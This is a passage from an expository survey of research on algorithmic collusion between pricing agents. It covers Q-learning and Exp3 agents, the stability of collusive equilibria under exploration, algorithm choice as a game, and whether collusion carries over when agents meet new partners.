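Without any intervention, the profit gain in the standard market averaged 88 percent over 20 runs. With both the penalty and the invented experiences, and λ at 0.2, it averaged 0.3 percent, and both agents charged almost exactly the one-shot Nash price. The penalty alone lowered the profit gain only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. The full method also greatly reduced collusion with three firms, with firms that choose quantities, and with neural networks.

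Sivachandran and Paleja also forced price cuts on trained agents. When agents had been trained without any intervention, the rival lowered its price too, and both agents' prices recovered within a few periods. After training with the penalty alone, at λ = 0.5, the rival did not react, and the agent that had cut its price returned to its old price by itself.

If punishment alone had kept prices high, removing it should have brought them down to the Nash level. They fell only partway, which suggests that some of the collusion was spurious, or became spurious once retaliation had gone. This inference is not certain, because the comparison of the two parts used λ = 0.2 while the forced price cuts used λ = 0.5, and some retaliation may have survived under the weaker penalty.

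The invented experiences had little effect while real rivals could still retaliate, which is better evidence that punishment matters. If the agents had kept prices high only because they did not know that undercutting was immediately profitable, these experiences should have corrected that and lowered prices. The same number of them did help bring prices down to the Nash level once the penalty discouraged retaliation. It seems that either retaliation or ignorance of the gains from undercutting can keep prices at least partly above the competitive level.

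The theory behind CURB does not show whether high prices can persist without punishment. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that with a large enough λ, no equilibrium that the agents settle on can include punishment, but they do not prove that prices in such an equilibrium are competitive. The proof also requires λ to be at least the difference between the highest and lowest possible profits, which is about 1 in the standard market on their scale, whereas the largest λ they tested was 0.5.

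The penalty may also lower prices for a reason unrelated to punishment. When a Q-learning agent is penalized, it lowers its estimate of the value of the price it just charged, while its estimates for other prices stay the same. This makes it more likely to try another price, and that extra exploration can also break up spurious collusion. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a control group of agents that receive a penalty of the same average size whether or not they retaliate.

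## Does a collusive equilibrium survive continued learning?

Most tests so far use frozen strategies or agents that have almost stopped exploring. A firm whose costs and customers keep changing has good reason to keep its agent learning and exploring. The agent then keeps making random price cuts, and the rival keeps revising its table in response. Under those conditions, even strategies that are exact best responses to each other may not last.

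### Rest points of learning

Whether two strategies form an equilibrium depends only on the game. A rest point of the learning process is a pair of tables or strategies that further updates leave unchanged on average. Two agents that always charge the monopoly price and have stopped exploring can be at a rest point without being in equilibrium. Permanent exploration removes such cases because the agents keep updating every cell of their tables.

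An equilibrium can also be a rest point that agents never settle on. Suppose two firms gradually move their prices towards the best response to each other's current price. If x and y are their distances from an equilibrium, and b is the change in a firm's best price when its rival's price rises by one unit, then close to the equilibrium

dx/dt = by − x and dy/dt = bx − y.

At the one-shot Nash price in the standard market, the demand formula gives b ≈ 0.42. If both firms start 10 cents above that price, each one's best price is only about 4 cents above it, so both move back toward the equilibrium. If b were 1.5, each firm's best price would be 15 cents above it, and both would move further away. Neither firm at the equilibrium price could gain by changing it, but even the smallest disturbance would start moving both firms away from it.

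### Exploration changes which equilibria exist

A rival that sometimes prices at random punishes and rewards less reliably, so exploration affects which strategies are best responses in the first place. Den Boer and colleagues worked out the conditions for the two-price game, in which C is the monopoly price and D the one-shot Nash price. They assume that each agent plays its best response to a rival that follows its strategy with probability 1 − ε and picks either price at random with probability ε. The agent's own future experiments do not enter the calculation, because the Q-learning update always assumes that the agent will choose its best-looking price next. Win-stay-lose-shift is then an equilibrium if

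δ > [2(T − R) + ε(P + R − S − T)] / [(1 − ε)(2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S))]

This formula and a similar one for grim trigger give these minimum discount factors:

| Exploration rate ε | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.265 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.292 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 0.515 | 0.95 | none |

At δ = 0.95, the thresholds are therefore about 0.515 for grim trigger and 0.292 for win-stay-lose-shift. Always charging D is an equilibrium at every exploration rate. More generally, Den Boer and colleagues prove that for any number of prices and every discount factor below 1, there is an exploration rate above which the only equilibrium is to charge the best price against a rival that prices at random, whatever happened before.

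Collusion becomes possible, but not certain, once exploration falls below the threshold. Den Boer and colleagues ran simulations in which exploration started at 29.2 percent and declined, so that win-stay-lose-shift was available almost from the first period. About 36 percent of these simulations reached that strategy, compared with 41 percent when exploration started at 100 percent.

### What one accidental price cut does

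If two grim-trigger agents have fixed strategies but each explores 10 percent of the time, both charge C in only 2.5 percent of periods in the long run. Half of the random choices match the price the strategy prescribes, so each agent charges the wrong price in 5 percent of periods. While both are charging C, one of them deviates to D about once every ten periods. From then on, both strategies prescribe D until both agents deviate to C in the same period, which happens about once in 400 periods.

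Two win-stay-lose-shift agents recover much faster, because they charge D for only one period after a slip. With the same 10 percent exploration, they both charge C in 82 percent of periods.

That calculation keeps the strategies fixed. If the agents go on learning, an accident also changes the estimates in their tables. Suppose two agents have learned win-stay-lose-shift at δ = 0.95 and have almost stopped exploring. After both have charged C, each agent's estimate is 6.750 for charging C again and 6.671 for charging D. If one agent then undercuts by accident, the other's estimate for C drops to about 6.70 at a learning rate of 0.15, and recovers by less than 1 percent of the shortfall per period. If the same agent undercuts by accident again within about 50 periods, the other's estimate for C falls below 6.671, and it starts undercutting because D now has the higher estimate.

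The pair may still return to cooperation, because the agent's estimate for D also falls once undercutting has disrupted it. But a run of bad luck can push strategies away from a rest point that attracts them on average, and how often that happens depends on the size of the gap between the two estimates.

### Which equilibria attract?

Possnig answers this question for actor-critic Q-learning. Like Frick's agent, an actor-critic agent keeps its profit estimates (the critic) separate from its strategy (the actor). Each period, it moves its strategy a small step towards the action with the highest estimated profit, with some random noise added. The steps shrink over time, but slowly enough that the strategy can still move any distance.

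With small steps, the noise averages out and the strategies follow a differential equation in which each agent moves towards its best response, as in the example with x and y. If the strategies settle at a point, it must be a Markov perfect equilibrium, but they may instead cycle without settling. The agents reach an attracting equilibrium with positive probability. They never settle on a repelling one, because the noise keeps pushing them off it. To classify an equilibrium, Possnig approximates the differential equation near it with a linear one and checks the eigenvalues. Small disturbances die out if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and some grow if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

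In Possnig's main example, two firms choose quantities, and the market price is randomly high or low, with a low price more likely when total output is large. Which equilibrium the agents can learn depends on the state they observe. If the state is last period's price, they can learn the one-shot Nash equilibrium whenever firms without memory could. Possnig also constructs a state with two values, A and B, that switches after a low price and stays the same after a high one. With this state, the one-shot equilibrium can become repelling while a collusive equilibrium is attracting.

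In that collusive equilibrium, firms produce little in state A and a lot in state B. If a firm overproduces in A, a low price becomes more likely, which moves both firms into B. A firm that cuts its output in B to escape the losses makes a high price more likely, which keeps both firms in B. In one simulation, agents that started close to the one-shot equilibrium moved close to the collusive one.

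These results do not carry over directly to the standard market. Possnig assumes that random events can move the agents from any state to any other whatever their strategies, whereas in the standard market last period's prices follow exactly from the strategies once exploration ends. He also assumes that the critic eventually tracks the true profits against the rival's current strategy, which removes much of the difficulty of learning against a rival that is also learning. Ordinary Q-learning does not meet this assumption. In *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, Possnig (2026) extends the approach to firms that set prices and again finds that the outcome depends on what the agents can observe and on market conditions.

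### Agents that share a table

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learning agents with one period of memory can move from always defecting to win-stay-lose-shift (Pavlov). The proof uses self-play, in which both agents choose from the same Q-table.

Without exploration, learning goes through three phases. The numbers below apply their conditions to the two-price game at δ = 0.95:

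1. Both agents charge D, and their estimate for D after (D,D) falls towards 4.46. If the estimate for C in that state started higher, they eventually switch to C there.
2. They now alternate, charging C after (D,D) and D after (C,C). The estimate for D after (C,C) approaches 5.57, the value of alternating forever. If the estimate for C in that state started above 5.57, they switch to C there too.
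3. Both charge C in every period. The estimate for C rises towards 6.75, and nothing changes any more.

The starting values have to be right. Applying Calvano and colleagues' starting values to this game would set the estimate for C at about 4.56 in every state. Agents sharing that table would reach the second phase and alternate forever.

The shared table also removes the main obstacle that den Boer and colleagues identified, because neither agent can switch to C alone and be undercut. The agents in this proof do not learn to punish. They always charge the same price, so they never reach a state in which one has undercut the other. They would charge D in such a state only because of the initial values in their table.

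Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore a little. With a small enough learning rate α, the agents reach either win-stay-lose-shift or the alternating strategy with high probability, in a number of periods proportional to 1/α. The proof relies on experiments being too rare to change the agents' preferences in the other states, and it doesn't show that the agents keep the strategy they reach. In simulations, cooperation disappeared when the agents chose the price that looked worse 20 percent of the time, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 in den Boer and colleagues' notation. Neural-network agents in self-play also learned win-stay-lose-shift.

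Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which agents with separate tables kept changing strategies but mostly played win-stay-lose-shift. Separate learners can settle permanently under other learning rules. *Quantifying the likelihood of collusion by provably convergent reinforcement learning* (2024), a conference talk, presents a proof that a decentralised variant of Q-learning converges in this game. The remaining question is how many starting points lead to each equilibrium.

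### Agents without memory

Xu and Zhao conclude instead that only competition survives. Their agents have separate tables and no memory, and play games such as the prisoner's dilemma or price competition with identical products. In these games, both agents choosing the lowest price is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where any agent that deviates alone does worse.

Without exploration, the agents can get stuck at any common price. Xu and Zhao let the agents explore at a constant rate and examine which prices they spend their time at as that rate approaches zero. At the lowest price, an agent that experiments alone with a higher price sells nothing, so its preferences do not change. Dislodging the pair takes at least two experiments close together. From any higher price, a series of single experiments, each followed by a long enough wait, can bring the agents down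 to the lowest price. When experiments are rare, two close together are far rarer, so the agents spend almost all their time competing. Xu and Zhao therefore attribute the high prices in simulations to insufficient learning.

The theorem is convincing for agents without memory. But such agents cannot punish, so it shows only that high prices without punishment are fragile. It does not show whether a strategy like win-stay-lose-shift would survive.

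The theorem also assumes that the agents have unlimited time. In simulations with a small constant exploration rate, the agents settled at the lowest price when δ was below about 0.75, but more patient agents did not reliably settle there before the runs ended.

Patience also raised prices in another of Xu and Zhao's experiments. When exploration faded away, memoryless agents with a discount factor δ of 0.95 settled on average prices of at least 0.69 for all but the highest learning rates, on a scale where the competitive price is 0.1 and the monopoly price is 1. With δ = 0, the average never exceeded 0.20. Xu and Zhao point out that the memoryless agents of Calvano and colleagues also gave no weight to the future. The low prices in that experiment may therefore be due more to impatience than to a lack of memory.

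### How much time do agents spend cooperating?

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study agents with one period of memory, separate Q-tables, permanent exploration and a constant learning rate. The agents therefore keep moving between strategies, and Meylahn and Schäfer measure cooperation by the share of time the agents spend in cooperative ones.

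If the learning rate is low enough, the agents provably keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best response to some opposing strategy, so no equilibrium, collusive or competitive, lasts forever. However, the proof covers only very low learning rates. For the simulated discount factors, the limit is below 0.0004, while the simulations use learning rates of 0.1 to 0.2.

To predict which equilibrium lasts longer, they look at the gap between an agent's estimates for C and D in each state. The agent changes its strategy when random fluctuations reverse the order of the two estimates, which is most likely where the gap is smallest. Under win-stay-lose-shift, the smallest gap is after (C,C) and (D,D), and without exploration it is δ(R − P) − (T − R). Under always charging D, it is P − S in every state. Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation dominates when the smallest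 gap under win-stay-lose-shift is the larger of the two, that is, when

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / [(1 − ε)(2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S))]

They tested this on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with ten runs of 200 million periods each. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for both outcomes. It is 1 for perfect prediction and at most 0.5 for a rule that always predicts the same outcome.

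| What the formula has to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies take up most of the time | 0.91–0.92 |
| Both agents charge D less than half the time | about 0.95 |
| Both agents charge C at least half the time | 0.6–0.7 |

The formula is very good at predicting when agents no longer compete most of the time, but much worse at predicting full cooperation. Near and above the boundary, the agents often charge different prices. Grim trigger rarely appears, as expected, since a single accident can end it.

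Predictions were also worse for patient agents and for agents that learned and explored slowly. In those cases, the agents' behavior often still depended on their starting point after 200 million periods. At learning and exploration rates of 0.025, the score for cooperative strategies fell to 0.82.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Memory | Tables | Exploration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
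| Xu and Zhao | None | Separate | Constant, close to zero | Only competition lasts |
| Bertrand and colleagues | One period | Shared | None or little | Agents reach cooperation |
| Den Boer and colleagues | One period | Separate | Fades to zero | 43% end in a collusive equilibrium |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | One period | Separate | Constant, 10–20% | Depends on payoffs and patience |

Memory explains why Xu and Zhao find that only competition survives, while the others find that cooperation lasts at least some of the time. Possnig's results fit this pattern because his agents can learn to collude only if the state contains something suitable for them to react to.

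The other differences appear in the two-price version of the standard market. With suitable starting values, the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues applies to this market, and agents that share a table learn to cooperate. But by Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, competition should dominate. At δ = 0.95 and without exploration, the smallest gap is 0.079 under win-stay-lose-shift and 0.105 under always charging D. With 10 percent exploration, they are 0.048 and 0.101. The required discount factor is above 1 in both cases, so no amount of patience would make cooperation the more stable outcome.

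Both results can be right, because one concerns whether agents reach cooperation and the other concerns how long they keep it. Den Boer and colleagues' simulations agree with the prediction. With separate tables and fading exploration, the pairs that reached win-stay-lose-shift stayed there because nothing disturbed them any more. When exploration stayed at 10 percent, there was substantially less collusion. The comparison is not exact, because Meylahn and Schäfer tested discount factors only up to 0.85.

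With 15 prices, the gap in value between the two best prices in a state can be tiny, because neighbouring prices earn nearly the same profit. Agents that kept exploring would therefore change their strategies constantly, but many of those changes would move a price by only four cents. This would make the smallest gap a poor guide to how long collusion lasts. A better measure would include only the changes that make undercutting profitable or stop prices from recovering, but nobody has yet calculated it for the standard market.

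## Would a firm keep its algorithm, and does collusion survive a new partner?

The tests so far hold each firm's learning program fixed and check whether its agent could set better prices. Both firms normally run the same program with the same settings. A real firm could replace its program, and an agent trained in advance would have to compete with a rival it had not trained against.

### A game of choosing algorithms

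Den Boer and colleagues treat the choice of program as a game in its own right. At the start, each firm picks an algorithm Π, a rule that turns all the data the firm has collected so far into its next price. Write r_i(Π_i, Π_j) for firm i's expected discounted profit over the whole run, including the periods when the algorithms are still learning. Two algorithms are in equilibrium if, for each firm,

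r_i(Π_i, Π_j) ≥ r_i(Π_i′, Π_j) for every alternative algorithm Π_i′.

A deviation now means switching algorithms. The rival keeps its algorithm, but that algorithm may learn a different strategy, because what it learns depends on the prices it encounters.

Two learned strategies can be in equilibrium even if the algorithms that learned them are not. If two Q-learning agents in the two-price game have both learned win-stay-lose-shift, neither firm can gain by switching to another strategy. But a firm that had chosen a different algorithm at the start would have faced a rival that had not yet learned anything, and could have profited from the rival's random prices or led it to learn a different strategy.

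A rival that has already learned win-stay-lose-shift has some protection against exploitation. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that a program could exploit such a rival by switching between win-stay-lose-shift and constant undercutting, just rarely enough that the rival never changes its strategy. With their two-price payoffs and δ = 0.95, the program would earn less this way than by cooperating. Constant undercutting earns 0.368 and 0.223 in alternate periods, an average of 0.295, while cooperating earns 0.3375 every period.

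### Q-learning against Exp3

Den Boer and colleagues test Exp3 as the alternative, a well-known algorithm that does not use states. It keeps a score for each price and charges a price with probability proportional to e^(η × score), where η determines how strongly it favours prices with high scores. It observes only the profit from the price it charged, so it gives more weight to profits from prices it was less likely to charge. This keeps the scores correct on average, even for prices it seldom tries.

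Exp3 comes with a guarantee about its regret, which is the gap between what the best single price would have earned in hindsight and what the algorithm did earn:

Regret_i = max over p of Σ δ^t π_i(p, p_j(t)) − Σ δ^t π_i(p_i(t), p_j(t))

Here p_j(t) is the rival's price in period t. Exp3's expected regret stays below a known bound whatever the rival does. The bound applies to the expected value because the algorithm chooses its own prices at random. Raising δ from 0.95 to 0.9999 multiplies the profit at stake by about 500 but the bound by only about 23, so the guarantee is much stronger for patient firms, relative to the profit at stake.

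A firm can have low regret without earning high profit, because the regret formula takes the rival's prices as given. A firm that always charges the one-shot Nash price against a grim-trigger rival has almost no regret, since the rival soon charges that price too. But the firm earns 0.223 per period, when it could have earned 0.3375 by cooperating.

Den Boer and colleagues simulated every pairing of the two algorithms in the standard 15-price market. They scored each firm's discounted profit on a scale where 0 is the one-shot Nash profit and 1 the monopoly profit:

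| Firm's algorithm | Rival's algorithm | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | Q-learning | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Exp3 | Exp3 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Q-learning | Exp3 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

At δ = 0.9999, which would suit a firm that changes its prices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent, a firm facing a Q-learner scores 0.62 with Exp3 and 0.49 with Q-learning. A firm facing Exp3 scores 0.37 with Exp3 and 0.26 with Q-learning. If these were the only two programs, the choice between them would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would choose Exp3 even though both would score higher if both used Q-learning.

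Switching to Exp3 against a Q-learner makes no measurable difference at δ = 0.95, the discount factor used in most of the evidence for collusion. Neither algorithm learns much in the few periods that matter to such an impatient firm.

Even the result at δ = 0.9999 does not show that Exp3 can break up established collusion. The scores cover 84,516 periods, and at the end the Q-learner still sets its price at random 71 percent of the time. Exp3 can do well just by finding a good price against a mostly random rival. By the demand formula, a firm that always charged 1.58 against a fully random rival would score about 0.8, and the rival would score about 0.03. The test does show that a firm using Q-learning gives up a lot of profit while it learns against a competitor, which is a good reason not to choose it.

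Firms may not search widely enough for any of this to matter. A firm that buys pricing software probably compares a few products and may never learn what another algorithm would have earned. Den Boer and colleagues concede that equilibria between algorithms are often too hard to compute, and they do not require one. They ask that anyone who calls an algorithm collusive either show that it performs well against reasonable competitors or explain why a firm would use it anyway. That standard seems fair, but a study of two identical Q-learners cannot meet it by itself.

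### Choosing how fast to learn

A firm might keep its algorithm and change only its settings. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study firms that choose a learning rate. Each firm's agent charges either a high or a low price and continuously adjusts the probability of the high price in whichever direction raises its immediate profit. The low price is always more profitable in the short run, so both agents end up charging it whatever learning rates the firms choose. The firms care about the profits they earn while the agents are still learning.

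In their example, each firm earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the low-priced firm earns 9 and the other earns −3. A firm therefore gains 1 by switching from the high price to the low one when its rival's price is high, and 2 when its rival's price is low. Because the gain is larger in the second case, an agent moves toward the low price faster once its rival has done so. With a learning rate of 1, its probability of charging the high price falls at a rate of 0.55 when the rival charges the high price 90 percent of the time, and at a rate of 1 when the rival never does.

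A firm that learns quickly undercuts its rival sooner, but it also brings the rival's price down sooner. When both agents start at 90 percent, the discount rate is 1 and the rival's learning rate is 1, the firm's best learning rate is about 0.908. In equilibrium, both firms choose a learning rate of about 0.479, and the agents take 2.5 units of time to settle on the low price. At this discount rate, those 2.5 units carry about 92 percent of the weight in a firm's total profit, so the firms lose little from the competition that follows.

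If a firm gains at least as much by undercutting a high-priced rival as by undercutting a low-priced one, learning faster slows the rival's learning or leaves it unchanged. Each firm then always wants to learn faster, so no equilibrium exists unless something caps the learning rate.

In the two-price version of the standard market, the gains are 0.030 against a high price and 0.105 against a low one, so a fast learner would make its rival learn faster here too. But slow learning is an equilibrium only if a firm also loses enough when its rival's price falls, and that is probably not the case here. When firms do not discount future profits, the equation that Askenazi-Golan and colleagues derive for a symmetric equilibrium has no solution at these payoffs.

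The result shows that firms can have reason to keep a slow-learning program, even though it would reach its most profitable price sooner if it learned faster. The result does not make learned collusion more stable, since prices always become competitive in the end.

### Can high prices be an equilibrium without threats?

Economists usually attribute high prices among competing algorithms either to a reward-punishment scheme or to a failure to optimise. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) construct a case that seems to involve neither.

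Two firms with no costs sell identical products, and all customers buy from the cheaper one. Customers will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. Prices must be multiples of 1/k, and in the one-shot equilibrium neither firm charges more than 2/k, which is close to zero when k is large.

One firm uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its average regret per period shrinks towards zero whatever its rival does. The other firm draws its price from the same probability distribution in every period, regardless of what the first firm does, so it cannot make threats.

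Suppose the second firm picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The learner sells at price p with probability 1 − p, so its expected profit is p(1 − p), and it eventually charges about 0.5. It then earns an average of 0.25 per period. The random pricer is cheaper in half of the periods and earns an average of 0.125 per period overall. Both earn far more than they would under competition.

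The second firm can do better by choosing its distribution carefully. Let it charge more than p with probability v/p for every p between v and 1, and charge exactly 1 with the remaining probability v. The learner then expects to earn p × v/p = v at any price in that range. Since it is indifferent, a tiny adjustment to the distribution is enough to make it settle just below 1. The second firm now sells whenever it draws a price below 1, and earns

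∫ p × (v/p²) dp = v ln(1/v), with the integral running from v to 1.

This is largest at v = 1/e, where each firm earns 1/e (about 0.37) and customers pay 2/e (about 0.74) on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same values numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

For this to be an equilibrium between algorithms, the learner has to meet a stricter condition, called no swap regret. For each price it charged, it must not have been able to gain appreciably by charging some other price in all the periods when it charged that one. Against such a learner, no algorithm earns appreciably more in the long run than the best fixed distribution of prices. The learner cannot do appreciably better either, because its rival never reacts and the learner finds the best reply. Neither firm then has more than a negligible incentive to switch algorithms.

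The best-response tests used on trained agents would give the wrong result in this case. A researcher who froze the learner at a price just below 1 would find that the other firm could earn nearly 1, instead of 0.37, by undercutting it every time. That gain would be temporary against the real learner, which would cut its price too. Two algorithms can thus be in equilibrium even though the strategies they settle on are far from best responses to each other.

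#### What this does to the definition of collusion

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats. Their example refutes the view that high prices require either programmed retaliation or a failure to optimise. It is less clear that the example involves no punishment, because the learner responds to lower prices by lowering its own, and without that response the other firm would undercut it. But the learner adjusts its prices only to increase its own profit, and nothing deters the learner in the same way.

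Harrington gives a broad and a narrow account of collusion, and the example fits only the broad one well. In the broad account, collusion is about "a firm causing rival firms to set supracompetitive prices", which the random pricer does. The narrow account requires a reward-punishment scheme, but in this example one firm's prices do not depend on its rival's.

The example also complicates attempts to regulate algorithms. If both firms use algorithms with no swap regret, prices become competitive, which is why other researchers had proposed treating such algorithms as non-collusive. But that pair is not in equilibrium in this market, because either firm could raise its profit from almost nothing to about 0.37 by switching to a fixed distribution of high prices.

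All of these results concern long runs in which later profits count as much as early ones, whereas at δ = 0.95 later profits count for much less. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove only very weak bounds, which guarantee the random pricer just under 1 percent of the monopoly profit. The figure of 0.74 comes from computation. Total sales in their model never fall when prices rise, which makes high prices more attractive than in the standard market.

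### Algorithms that can read each other

Firms in these models choose an algorithm once. In Salcedo's (2016) *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, they can revise it from time to time, possibly after seeing their rival's algorithm. Within certain parameter ranges, the firms' joint profits eventually come close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

A two-day example from Salcedo's slides shows why a readable algorithm can keep prices high. Each firm earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the firm with the lower price earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1's program plays tit-for-tat and responds within the day. Firm 2 reads this program and chooses a price, knowing that there is a probability μ that firm 1 can revise its program before the second day.

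- If firm 2 charges the low price, firm 1 matches it, so firm 2 earns 1 on the first day. On the second day it earns 1, or at most 3 if firm 1 has revised. It can expect at most 2 + 2μ in total.
- If firm 2 charges the high price, it earns 2 on the first day, and 2 again on the second unless firm 1 has revised. It can expect at least 4 − 2μ.

The high price is better whenever μ is below one-half. Firm 1's program works as a commitment because firm 2 can see how the program will respond and knows it probably won't change soon.

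Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, describe how firms reach the monopoly price when revisions are rare. A firm that finds its rival always charging the high price switches to always charging the low one. The rival responds with tit-for-tat. At first, tit-for-tat earns the rival no more than always charging the low price would, but it gives the first firm a reason to raise its price. At its next revision, the first firm also adopts tit-for-tat, and both charge the high price from then on.

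Lamba and Zhuk object that Salcedo's result holds only in the limit where firms almost never revise their algorithms. The outcome depends on how much weight firms give to the time after the next revision. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, that weight falls to 0.5 only if a firm revises about once in 20 years. With five revisions a year, it is about 0.99. When they computed the subgame perfect equilibria, monopoly was the only outcome at a weight of 0.4, but at 0.85 there were many outcomes, including competition.

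Lamba and Zhuk consider many of the equilibria at high weights too complicated to be realistic. If each firm's choice can depend only on its rival's current algorithm, they prove that both firms earn at least the competitive profit and that at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. Part of this result depends on their assumption that, when two algorithms could settle at more than one price level, they settle at the one preferred by the firm that last revised its algorithm. For example, two tit-for-tat programs could stay at the low price as easily as at the high one.

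Q-learning agents do not read each other's code, so these results do not explain the high prices in the standard simulations. A firm could still work out a rival's frozen strategy by trying prices and watching the response, as the attacker in Rocher and colleagues' study did.

### Meeting a new partner

Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms might avoid the cost of learning by training their agents in a simulation first. Den Boer and colleagues doubt this would work, because a firm can learn what its customers will pay only by selling to them. Even if the simulation modeled demand accurately, the agent would still face a rival with a different training history.

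Calvano and colleagues tested whether collusion carries over by giving trained agents new partners. They switched off exploration but let the agents keep updating their tables. The average profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then rose quickly as the agents abandoned prices that had worked only with their old partners. The agents settled in less than a tenth of their original training time, at a profit gain somewhat below the original level. Switching exploration back on restored that level.

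The recovery took tens of thousands of periods. If a firm changes its prices every 15 minutes, 40,000 periods last more than a year. The recovery was far shorter than the original training, but still much too long to matter at δ = 0.95.

Without further learning, collusion does not recover. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum and Zahn moved trained agents into testing environments, where collusion consistently broke down and prices tended towards the Nash level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's frozen agents also lost most of their price increase when re-paired. When Eschenbaum and Zahn let their agents resume learning, collusion returned, but only in the environment where the agents were now learning. Training in several environments one after another did not produce agents that could collude regardless of environment.

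A later version of the study, from 2022, attributes the breakdown to overfitting, meaning that each agent has learned responses suited to one particular rival. Restricting the strategies the algorithms could learn reduced overfitting and made collusion carry over to new partners.

The two-price game suggests how such a restriction could help. It has only one high price to agree on, and agents that have learned win-stay-lose-shift can switch partners and keep cooperating. On a 15-price grid, the ways that pairs return to high prices differ too much for agents to keep cooperating after a switch.

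But a firm cannot restrict its rival's program. Eschenbaum and Zahn think this kind of collusion requires coordinated algorithm design, along with frequent interaction and a stable environment. If they are right, competition authorities should pay attention to how firms come to use similar programs, for instance by agreeing on a design.

### Choosing among trained strategies

A rational firm would take the risk of meeting a stranger into account when choosing what to deploy. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, build a game around this choice. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and sorted the resulting strategies by two measures: how much a strategy earned with its training partner, and how much it earned against a rival playing a best response to it. These measures define three groups:

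- Colluding strategies did well with their partners but badly against a best response.
- Robustly colluding strategies did well against both.
- Less colluding strategies earned little with their partners and had middling results against a best response.

Each firm either picks a group of strategies and a learning rate for further updates, or starts from a random strategy and learns quickly. The program then draws a strategy from the chosen group and never pairs two agents that trained together. The firms play 10,000 periods, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues recorded the average profits from each combination of choices and looked for combinations that were equilibria.

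When both firms had costs of 1, Luo and colleagues found an equilibrium in which both chose a colluding strategy with a high learning rate, and the profit gain was about 70 percent. In another equilibrium, the firms mixed colluding and robustly colluding strategies, and the profit gain was about 50 percent. Agents that had trained together had a profit gain above 80 percent with little or no further learning. The researchers suggest that such a pattern could help reveal prior coordination.

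This is the best evidence so far that firms could have reason to choose agents that collude with strangers. But the equilibria hold only for the options firms were given. When firms could also choose lower starting estimates for their agents, which represent more pessimism about cooperation, the equilibrium at 70 percent disappeared, because pessimistic, robustly colluding agents could exploit the optimistic ones. In the new equilibria, both firms chose pessimistic, robustly colluding agents, and profits were lower. Shorter play also reduced collusion.

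The results also depend on the type of algorithm. Agents trained with the bandit algorithm Upper Confidence Bound colluded more than Q-learners overall, but a rival playing a best response could often exploit them. A Q-learner that started from random values was a good reply to most of these agents. Luo and colleagues also tested large language models over 50 periods and again found equilibria with collusive prices. Models whose prompts included a more collusive history tended to return to high prices even after a rival exploited them.

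They report no evidence of credible threats in any of the trained pairs, which fits the rarity of subgame perfect equilibria in the standard market. If collusion is still rational in their game, it may be because agents that keep learning change their strategies when undercut, so a rival cannot exploit them for long.

Collusion no longer persisted when one firm's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. Given a choice, the low-cost firm did better by competing, and it chose less collusive strategies that barely adapted. The high-cost firm chose slow-learning strategies, most of them robustly collusive. Calvano and colleagues had reported a profit gain of about 76 percent with an even larger cost difference, but their firms had to use the same algorithm.
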